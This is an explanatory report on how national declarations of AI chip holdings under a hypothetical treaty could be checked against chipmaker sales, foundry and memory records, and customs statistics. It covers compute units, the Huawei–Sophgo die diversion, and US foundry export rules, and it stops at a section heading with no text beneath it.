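# Checking national compute declarations under an AI treaty against chipmaker, customs and cloud records

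## Compute declarations and the records that could test them

A compute declaration is a state's formal report to a treaty body of the AI chips or computing capacity it holds. AI chips are processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. A treaty could use these declarations to sort states into tiers, with different obligations depending on how much capacity each state has. No such treaty exists. If one did, it would depend at first on figures that each state reported about itself. But chipmakers also record what they sell, customs offices record what crosses the border, and cloud providers record what they run and for whom. An outside body could check a state's declaration against those records.

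### Why a treaty would count computing capacity

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restricts computing power as a proxy for what an AI system can do. Most people who want to restrict dangerous AI would rather restrict capabilities directly, but Scher and colleagues explain that nobody can predict with confidence what a new model will do before its developers train it. Computing power is a practical proxy because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few factories make. Algorithms and data matter too, but they don't appear in customs records.

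The usual device is a compute threshold, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define as a quantity of compute above which a violation becomes possible. Thresholds in published proposals mostly apply to a training run or a cluster of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for instance, requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A tier carries the idea up to the level of the state: add up everything the state has and compare the total with a boundary. (The United States has sorted countries into tiers in its own export rules, but to ration access to American chips.)

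Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether it can be verified. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into confirming that declared computing follows the rules and confirming that no undeclared computing exists. By "declared" they mean self-reported. Trade and sales records are mainly relevant to the second task.

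### What a state would declare, and why it might misreport

The draft by Scher and colleagues describes the paperwork most concretely. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would submit a register of its chip clusters with their location, the type and quantity of chips, serial numbers where available, and the connections between chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, at home or abroad. The register would not record who owns the chips. A treaty with tiers would probably need that information, because chips in one country can belong to a company in another.

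*Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead proposes that the custodians of AI hardware report their computation to both a national agency and an international office. That would give the treaty body a second set of figures, though a government could still pressure the companies that supply them.

A state near the boundary between two tiers could change its tier by slightly misreporting its compute, while a state far from any boundary would gain little by doing so. The incentive can be to report too much or too little. If the higher tier brings inspections or limits on training, the state has a reason to report too little. It could leave chips off the list, claim to have scrapped more than it did, or split clusters so that each falls below the size that counts. The draft explicitly forbids splitting clusters for this purpose.

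A state might benefit from reporting too much compute and being placed in a higher tier. The draft's governing council starts with the United States and China and may later admit states with particular leverage over AI development, so a large declared stock could help a state's case for a seat. If a later agreement froze capacity at declared levels, an inflated first declaration would leave room to grow. A state that had secretly passed chips to someone else might also keep them on its books to hide the transfer. Overreporting is easier to catch than underreporting, at least in principle, because inspectors can ask to see a chip that a state says it has.

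### How close diplomacy has come

Governments have not announced anything close to a system of chip declarations. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which adds that Washington had tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in public Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to stay under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the one specific commitment,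 saying that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Britain has the broader ambition of an international agreement on human control of AI. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a "Manchester Compact" to come out of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks; a count of chips is not among the reported subjects. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026) points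 out that the British effort needs the support of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own, much stricter agreement does not yet exist.

### The path of one chip and the people who record it

Suppose one H100 ends up in a data centre in a state near a tier boundary. Its paper trail starts at Nvidia, which designs the chip but does not build it. Nvidia holds the part number, the performance specification that everyone later uses to compute capacity, and the orders it places with suppliers.

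Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) then makes the logic die, the part that does the arithmetic. Nearly all AI chips pass through TSMC, whoever designed them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles public data on AI hardware. The main exception is Huawei, whose Ascend chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025. A foundry like TSMC records each wafer's customer, production batch and number of working dies, but it has no particular need to know which country a die will end up in.

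Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the logic die. They ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and logic in a single package. Each chip model uses a set amount of memory, so the memory makers' invoices offer an independent check on the number of finished chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. After packaging, the chip goes through final tests, and from about this point it usually has its own serial number.

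The H100 next goes to a server assembler, which mounts it on a board, typically with seven others. The chip becomes harder to trace at this stage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which can be the assembler rather than the company that will run the chip. Nvidia's sales ledger may therefore list a factory in one country for a chip bound for another. The assembler knows which chip went into which server and who bought the server. If the buyer is a distributor, tracing the chip to the final customer depends on the distributor's invoice and delivery address, and each resale adds another record that somebody could falsify. Diversion, which means sending goods to a buyer or place other than the one stated, tends to happen around this stage.

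When the server leaves one country and enters another, the exporter and the importer each file a customs declaration. It gives the value, the quantity or weight, the partner country, the country of origin (where the goods were made) and an HS code, the internationally shared six-digit number for a class of goods. The declaration therefore identifies a class of machine, but not that the server contains, for example, eight H100s. The exporter may also need a licence that names the end user. If the server only passes through a port on its way elsewhere (transshipment), the port's country may have a record of chips that didn't stay there.

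The data centre operator enters the server in an asset register. An operator that rents out computing also has contracts and usage logs. Weeks or months can pass between a chip's delivery and its first use, so two accurate records with the same date can differ on whether the state "has" the chip.

### Converting a list of chips into capacity

Counting chips alone would mislead a treaty body, because newer chips are much more powerful than older ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the computing power in those shipments doubled.

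One common unit of compute is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the same figure for an H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a state with one million TPUv7s has about 2.3 million H100e.

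US export rules use total processing performance (TPP) instead. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the numbers multiplied

MacTOPS are trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the formula doubles them because each step counts as two operations. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 989 by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,184.

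The two measures usually rank chips alike, because halving the bit length of the numbers a chip processes roughly doubles its speed. They can differ for a chip with no 8-bit mode. Epoch AI uses such a chip's 16-bit speed instead, and if that is still divided by the H100's 8-bit speed, the chip's H100e is half what its TPP would imply. A state with many older chips of this kind could fall above or below a boundary depending on which rule the negotiators picked.

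Both also use chips' rated specifications instead of measured performance. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times, because memory and communication between chips matter as well as raw speed. Two states with equal H100e might therefore be able to run very different amounts of AI. Since the capacity sold worldwide each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, a threshold fixed in H100e would also need frequent revision to keep covering the same kind of state.

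### The stock identity

Every check of a declaration against outside records uses the same piece of bookkeeping:

closing stock = opening stock + domestic production + imports − exports − retirements

All the terms have to be in one unit, such as H100e, and cover one period. The draft by Scher and colleagues would provide data for each term. Successive registers would give the opening and closing stock, monitors at factories would count production, transfer notices would record imports and exports, and destruction certificates would record retirements.

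Suppose a state that makes no chips starts the year with 80,000 H100e. It imports 30,000, re-exports 5,000 and scraps 2,000, so it should end the year with 103,000. If it declares 95,000, then 8,000 H100e are unaccounted for, and if a treaty tier boundary sits at 100,000, that gap determines its obligations. However, most of Epoch AI's sales estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the import figure were equally uncertain, true imports could be anywhere from 20,000 to 45,000, and the closing stock anywhere from 93,000 to 118,000. That range includes the declared 95,000, so public estimates would not be enough to show that the declaration is false. The treaty body would need the sellers' own sales records.

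Opening stock is hard to verify when a treaty begins because it includes every chip acquired before monitoring started. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing capacity to enter a control regime through declarations at that point, and they regard hidden capacity as the hardest part of the problem. Sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's stock even if chips never wore out. As long as that growth continues, an error in the opening stock shrinks relative to the total.

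Retirements look like the easiest term to inflate. The buyer and seller both keep accounts of a sale, but the only evidence that a chip was scrapped may be its owner's statement. Epoch AI makes no explicit deduction for retirements, while the draft treaty counts a broken chip as working until the treaty body has certified its destruction.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

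The identity does not define what it means for a state to "hold" a chip. An American cloud company might install chips in Malaysia and rent them to a developer in China. Malaysian customs would record an import, the American company would list the chips among its assets, and the rental contract would name the Chinese developer. Even if all three records were accurate, the same chips could count toward three states or none under a carelessly drafted treaty.

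Customs data help show where chips are. Epoch AI, combining customs records with domestic production, estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Sales data help show who owns the chips, but are less useful for locating them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company but identified facilities housing only 15% of the total. Ownership can also be unclear, since a data centre developer or outside investors may share title to the chips with the technology company that runs them.

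The company that uses chips may not own them. OpenAI used computing equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 but owned very little of it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Use can be hard to measure even when the owner is known. The estimate for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents, largely because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between its own laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products.

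The draft by Scher and colleagues assigns chips by location, making each party responsible for the clusters within its jurisdiction. This is probably sensible because inspectors can visit a building, but it leaves out remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network. A state could stay in a low tier, and still declare truthfully, by renting computing power abroad instead of importing chips. Epoch AI's estimates of chip smuggling into China have the same limit, since they count hardware physically moved into the country and exclude cloud computing that Chinese customers rent elsewhere.

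## Sales and production records of chipmakers and foundries

A chip appears in its maker's records before it enters any state's stock. Together, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC could probably give an exact count of most of the world's AI chips. They publish only a small part of this data, mostly in dollars, so outsiders have to estimate the number of chips from revenue.

### What the companies know and what they publish

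Nvidia and AMD know how many chips of each model they ordered and shipped, and which company paid for them. They should also have the serial numbers. Google sets the overall architecture of its TPUs, while Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom can therefore count the TPUs it delivered, but Google decides where to install them. TSMC has wafer and die records and a count of the packages it finished.

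Josh You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how Epoch AI estimates sales without access to any of this. The starting point differs a lot between companies:

| Chips | Public starting point | Main unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarterly revenue from data-centre computing | Split between models, average prices |
| AMD Instinct | Quarterly data-centre revenue, which includes ordinary server processors | AI chips' share, split between models, prices |
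| Google TPU | Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors | Google's share, split between models, price per chip |
| Amazon Trainium | Size of two large data-centre campuses | Those campuses' share of all Trainium chips |
| Huawei Ascend | Counts by outside analysts | Which count to trust, speed of each chip |

Amazon designs chips for its own data centres and rents them out instead of selling them, so there is no sales figure to divide by a price. You et al. instead start from about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi, estimate that these are about half of the total, and arrive at 2 to 3 million chips by the end of 2025. A treaty body would do better to request invoices from TSMC and the design firms that work for Amazon.

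### Turning revenue into chips

For Nvidia, one line gives the number of chips of each model, ready for conversion into H100e:

chips = computing revenue × hardware share × model's share of sales ÷ average price

The first input comes from Nvidia's accounts. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its data-centre division took in $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from computing and the rest from networking equipment. You and colleagues deduct a few per cent for software and cloud services. They divide the remainder among chip models using remarks from Nvidia's earnings reports, such as the statement that the Blackwell generation had reached nearly 70% of computing revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Prices come from journalists and analysts, who often disagree. Published figures for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some sources quote the price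 of the chip alone and others a share of the price of a complete server.

For the first quarter of 2022, for example, the dataset lists 147,645 A100s (the H100's predecessor) at about $12,000 each, or $1.77 billion in all. An A100 has about 0.315 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so these chips equal 46,554 H100e. To get an error range, the model repeats the calculation many times with prices and shares drawn at random from plausible ranges. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 35,763 and 60,376 H100e, about a factor of 1.3 either way.

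Nvidia has occasionally published totals that can be used as a check. In late 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. These figures don't quite fit the company's accounts. You et al. attribute about $126 billion to Hopper, which would buy 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Their model gives 4.3 million.

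That looks like a good match with Huang's figure, but it is partly built in. In January 2026 Epoch AI's researchers corrected a coding error that had made prices too high. The corrected model produced more Hopper chips than Nvidia had apparently sold, so they raised their price assumptions and ended up almost where they had started. The newer Blackwell generation is a fairer test. The model gives 2.54 million chips through October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia disclosed. (Huang's slide actually had 6 million, because he counted the two dies in each package separately. A treaty would have to define a chip before anyone could use such a figure.)

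An error of 15% is small for an estimate of worldwide sales based on public accounts, but it is about twice the gap in the earlier example.

The estimates for Google are less certain because they need more steps. Broadcom had about $20 billion in AI semiconductor revenue in its 2025 fiscal year. Its executives said custom processors made up about 65% of that, or $13 billion, of which Google probably accounted for around $12 billion. Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so You and colleagues estimate what each model costs to make and add Broadcom's profit. At their central guess of a 60% gross margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. They estimate a price of $12,000 for the TPUv7, while one semiconductor research firm estimates $8,000. The lower price would imply 50% more chips for the same spending.

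Revised assumptions can also change estimates of total computing capacity much more than estimates of the chip count. In January 2026 Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer TPU models faster than it had previously thought, and that Broadcom's margins were lower. Its estimate of total TPU computing capacity rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of chips rose by only about 5%.

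### The latest totals

The world's cumulative AI computing capacity passed 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates to 8 January. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a later article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100e. In July 2026 the New York Times, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, gave a figure of 20 million individual chips. These two totals describe quite different amounts of computing, because newer chips are worth several H100s each.

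Any total for the world's AI compute goes out of date quickly. Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 came to about 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. In its comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. That would exceed the world's accumulated total as of January, though the two figures aren't exactly comparable because the Nvidia figure converts chips to H100e by TPP and the January total by 8-bit speed.

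Accounts also lag behind the newest products. In late October 2026, Nvidia had recently started shipping its Rubin chips, but Epoch AI noted that Nvidia's latest accounts, which ran to July, contained no Rubin sales. An estimate based on those accounts would miss the most powerful chips then arriving in data centres.

### Memory and packaging as a ceiling

A second way to check output is to count the parts. Each Blackwell chip, for example, joins two logic dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Nvidia bought 8 million suitable stacks, it could finish at most a million Blackwells, whatever its sales records showed. The memory makers are separate companies in different countries, so falsifying their invoices along with Nvidia's sales records would take a good deal of coordination.

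Some components give a much tighter upper limit on AI chip production than others. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025. They also used about 80 to 85% of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, an advanced packaging method that places logic and memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon. But they took only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because phones and PCs use those wafers too. A large rise in AI chip production could therefore go unnoticed in total wafer counts, but it would be hard to miss in HBM or CoWoS records.

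Comparisons of wafer and chip records need to account for production time. In another analysis, Epoch AI allows 16 weeks between logic wafers and finished chips, and 8 weeks for memory. Chips that came out in 2025 therefore used logic wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Epoch estimates that 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers were made worldwide in that period, by dividing TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process by estimated wafer prices and scaling up for TSMC's market share of about 90%. It measures memory in dollars, using Micron's estimates that the HBM market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

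The public version of this check also depends on guesses about prices. It isn't fully independent of the sales estimates, because the figures for how many components each designer used build on Epoch AI's own chip counts. Only the figures for what TSMC and the memory makers could have delivered are independent of those estimates.

Outside analysts have already misjudged a ceiling on chip supply. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used estimates of TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. now estimate about 2 million. TSMC's packaging records would have settled the question, and they are probably among the most useful documents a treaty body could request.

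Companies can also stockpile parts. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, after the United States announced new controls and before the deadline for complying with them. Comparing that month's memory with that month's chips would have shown far more memory than the chips needed. The ceiling therefore has to cover a longer period and carry unused parts forward, as the stock identity does with chips.

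### Billing addresses and middlemen

A treaty body would need to know which country received the chips, as well as how many exist. Company accounts can be badly misleading about which country that was.

Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 put 18% of revenue under Singapore, because it sorted sales by the customer's billing address. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. The difference was more than $20 billion out of total revenue of about $130 billion, enough to buy several hundred thousand H100s. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the goods almost always went elsewhere. A treaty body that treated the billing figures as imports would accuse Singapore of hiding chips that were never shipped there.

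Sorting sales by the customer's headquarters wouldn't show which country the chips are in. Microsoft's purchases for a data centre in Ireland would count as American, and a Chinese company's purchases for a site in Malaysia would count as Chinese. Headquarters figures could help with a treaty that assigned chips to the owner's home state, but the draft by Scher and colleagues assigns them by location. The treaty body would need delivery addresses, which sellers have but don't publish.

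Even the delivery address may belong to a middleman. Servers that Nvidia assembled itself accounted for only about 20% of its data-centre revenue, according to a 2023 estimate cited by You and colleagues. Other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, assembled or sold most of the rest. The treaty body would have to match Nvidia's serial numbers for those chips with the assembler's records to learn even the first country where they were used.

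Sales records are more informative when a company makes a model for one market. After American controls began in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and later the H20 for China, so the model name indicates the intended destination. ChinaTalk uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, equal to roughly 224,000 H100e. It estimates that all lawful purchases from foreign chipmakers total about 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Most of that uncertainty comes from the older A100, which Nvidia sold in the same form everywhere.

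### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

A foundry's records can show the correct number of chips sold but name the wrong customer. American sanctions barred Huawei from ordering advanced chips from TSMC, so a Chinese chip designer called Sophgo placed orders instead. Alper reported for Reuters that the chips TSMC made for Sophgo later turned up inside Huawei's AI processors. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, describes Sophgo in a letter as a Huawei front company that obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024 (*Moolenaar*, 2026).

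The best-known count of the Ascend dies Huawei acquired from TSMC comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at more than 2.9 million. The House Select Committee on China's *Chinese Chip Production Lags Far Behind U.S. Thanks To American Export Controls* (2025) refers to nearly three million "chips", which probably means the same dies. Government officials gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, a lower figure of more than 2 million dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

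Huawei's Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. ChinaTalk's conversions imply about 0.34 H100e for a 910B and 0.77 for a 910C. At those rates, 2.9 million dies could supply roughly 1 to 1.1 million H100e, and 2 million dies about 0.7 to 0.8 million. The gap between the two counts, measured in H100e, is about three times the stock at which the earlier example placed its tier boundary.

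TSMC's production records presumably contained the right number of dies, but under Sophgo's name. A treaty body that added up production by customer would have credited the dies to the wrong company, and the fraud came to light only after somebody found them in Huawei's products. Once the link was known, the production count put a limit on how many Ascends Huawei could have built from foreign dies.

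In September 2025, after the Sophgo case, Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC. Neither is an AI chip, so a treaty wouldn't count them directly, but buying them from TSMC would free Chinese factories to make more AI chips. Such purchases would also suggest that TSMC's customer checks were still missing some shell companies.

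### What American rules now ask of foundries

The United States responded with the foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, set it out in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under the rule, regulators presume, unless shown otherwise, that any logic chip a foundry makes with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled data-centre AI chip that needs an export licence. The presumption also applies to the outside companies that package and test chips.

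The Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes three ways a chip could avoid the presumption. The US government could have approved or authorised its designer, the foundry could have verified the chip itself, or an approved packaging company could have confirmed that it contained fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion. There are 24 approved packaging companies worldwide, including Samsung.

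Approved designers include Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but no company from mainland China. "Authorised" is a provisional status for designers that have applied for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the application deadline to 31 December 2026, after which an applicant can hold the provisional status for 180 days. Foundries that export to authorised designers must make extra customer checks and report on them, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that the reports are quarterly. Foundries send them to the US government, but a treaty body could use almost the same form.

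For more than a year it was unclear how much of this applied. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip controls tied to the foundry rule. In his August 2026 letter, Moolenaar asked the bureau to confirm that the foundry rule remained in force. He warned that foundries might otherwise feel free to send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

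Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule effective 19 November 2026 withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the foundry presumption and made it harder to overcome. Designers can no longer rely on the foundry's own verification or on a packaging company's transistor count if they are located, or their ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia, other countries of concern, Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The concern was that Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia would split a design into pieces below the transistor limit and have each piece made separately, just as a cluster can be split to stay under a reporting threshold.

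TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence, according to people familiar with the matter in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Its guidance also calls for closer checks of customers' operating locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries abroad. These details might have exposed Sophgo earlier.

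TSMC will learn more from these checks about who owns its customers, which would help a treaty body. However, TSMC can no longer release an affected Chinese design by testing its computing power and other technical features, so the treaty body would lose the test data needed to convert the chip into H100e. Some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November, according to a source quoted in The Straits Times. The change may push them to Chinese foundries, and TSMC would have no record of the chips made there.

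### Chips made inside China

Chinese production is the largest gap in the records that outsiders hold. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 Ascend production range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (Patel and colleagues). Epoch AI's sales data use about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100e (range 450,000 to 620,000). The Commerce Department's 200,000 chips would amount to only about 154,000 H100e even if all of them were 910Cs, far below Epoch AI's range. You and colleagues suggest that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China.

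This possible explanation points to a problem with the stock identity. Suppose TSMC made the logic dies, Samsung made the memory, and Huawei put them together in China. The finished chip could count as domestic production while its die also appeared in the records as an import from Taiwan, so adding both would count the same computing capacity twice. The simplest fix would be to count a chip only after it is packaged and to record loose dies and memory separately. Without the separate record, a state could stockpile a million dies and truthfully declare no chips.

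Outsiders can partly check Huawei's AI chip production against its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues estimate that China had acquired 13 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They therefore predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign memory.

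Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips. Half are a new model, the 950PR, which seems to use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. Only about 320,000 use domestic HBM or newly smuggled stacks. Huawei got past the limit set by HBM supply largely by changing the design, so inspectors can rely on component counts only if they know what goes into each chip. The new chips are weak, though, and all 1.5 million Ascends equal about 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

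Smuggled memory can also be hidden in other products. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. The memory makers would have recorded the first sale accurately, but the next invoice would have been for a chip nobody intended to use.

Factory capacity gives a much looser limit on AI chip production. SMIC, China's leading foundry, had an estimated advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. It used a fairly small share for Huawei's Ascend AI chips because the smaller processors in phones were easier to make without defects. Huawei is also building its own factories. China could therefore make more AI chips by making fewer phone processors, and the factories would probably look much the same in satellite images. The records that would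 reveal the change belong to SMIC, CXMT and Huawei, and the Chinese government, whose declaration inspectors would be checking, has power over all three companies.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI chip companies had supplied about 904,000 H100e in total, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Around 204,000 of these came from companies other than Huawei. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had sold about 470,000 chips, equivalent to only 70,500 H100e. Several of the companies plan to list on stock exchanges, and their prospectuses should contain better sales figures. ChinaTalk's total leaves out the smallest designers, which publish no usable specifications. It also includes Chinese-designed chips with TSMC dies, so it overstates what Chinese factories made.

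China may already have published something close to a national total. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article cited a government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). The reader didn't give the bit length of those operations, so the number of chips this represents is unclear. It equals about 1.6 million H100s at the chip's 16-bit speed, but only about 800,000 at its 8-bit speed.

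## What customs statistics can and cannot count

When a server enters Malaysia, the importer has to declare it to Malaysian customs, whether Nvidia sent the bill to Singapore or California. Customs records therefore help show which country hardware enters, the weakest point in company accounts, and nearly every state already keeps them. But governments designed customs categories for collecting duty, and AI chips usually cross borders inside other products, such as servers.

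### From an import entry to a trade figure

The importer or its broker files an entry for each shipment and chooses the tariff code, usually from the invoice and the product description. Customs officers check only a small share of entries against the goods. In the United States the code has ten digits. The first six are the international HS code and the last four are specific to the United States, so those four may mean something else in another country or not exist there.

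The national statistics office then adds up the entries by product code, partner country and month. It drops company names and product descriptions and publishes total values, often with a quantity or weight. Most countries also send their totals to the United Nations, where they are generally available only by six-digit product code.

Some countries are hard to find in the combined data. BACI, a research database built from the UN figures, lists Taiwan under "Other Asia, nes", meaning "not elsewhere specified" (World Trade Atlas, 2026). In 2024 that group had the largest share of the world total for integrated circuits, at 23.9%, ahead of China and South Korea.

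The totals can also count one chip several times. Miller (2025) explains in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* that the UN treats Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip sent from one to the other counts as an export. He puts world chip exports at around $800 billion in 2023, although chipmakers worldwide sold only $627 billion of chips in 2024. Much of the difference probably comes from chips that crossed more than one border.

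A treaty body could avoid some of these problems by asking states for the original customs entries, which name the importer and describe the goods. Researchers outside government have to work with the totals.

### The codes for AI hardware

AI chips mostly travel under four six-digit codes:

| HS code | What it covers | AI hardware | Ordinary goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Packaged AI chips shipped loose | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |
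| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers, such as Nvidia's DGX | Ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | Boards that hold several AI chips, such as Nvidia's HGX | Adapters and controllers |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Accelerator cards | Motherboards, gaming graphics cards |

Much of the trade under these codes is in ordinary goods. World imports under 8542.31 came to $304 billion in 2023, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue in its following fiscal year was about a third of that, and most of its chips would have crossed borders under other codes.

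The codes for servers and parts are a better guide, but they have the same problem. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a paper by four US Federal Reserve economists, defines AI-related trade as the sum of codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. It leaves out 8542.31 because that code mixes AI and non-AI components. It also leaves out laptops, which have their own code. By this measure, AI-related trade exceeded $272 billion in the first half of 2025 (about $45 billion a month), 65% more than a year earlier.

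The same series was already high before the AI boom. World imports under the three codes were about $24 billion in January 2022 and $20 billion in February, according to the data tables published with the note (Federal Reserve, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only $1.77 billion of A100s, then its main AI chip, in that whole quarter. Even allowing for other AI chips and the price of the servers around them, nearly all of the early 2022 trade must have been ordinary computer equipment. If ordinary trade stayed at about that level, it still made up almost half of the total in 2025.

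Countries also classify the same hardware differently. The United States and Taiwan each reported roughly $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes in July 2025. The US figures put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan's put more under each of the other two codes. Even published guides disagree: de Soyres and colleagues place Nvidia's HGX boards under 8471.80, while Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Nvidia itself uses 8471.50. Adding the three codes together removes most of this difference, at the cost of mixing complete servers with loose parts. (Larger gaps between two countries' figures can have other causes, including diversion.)

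### The graphics processors missing from US imports

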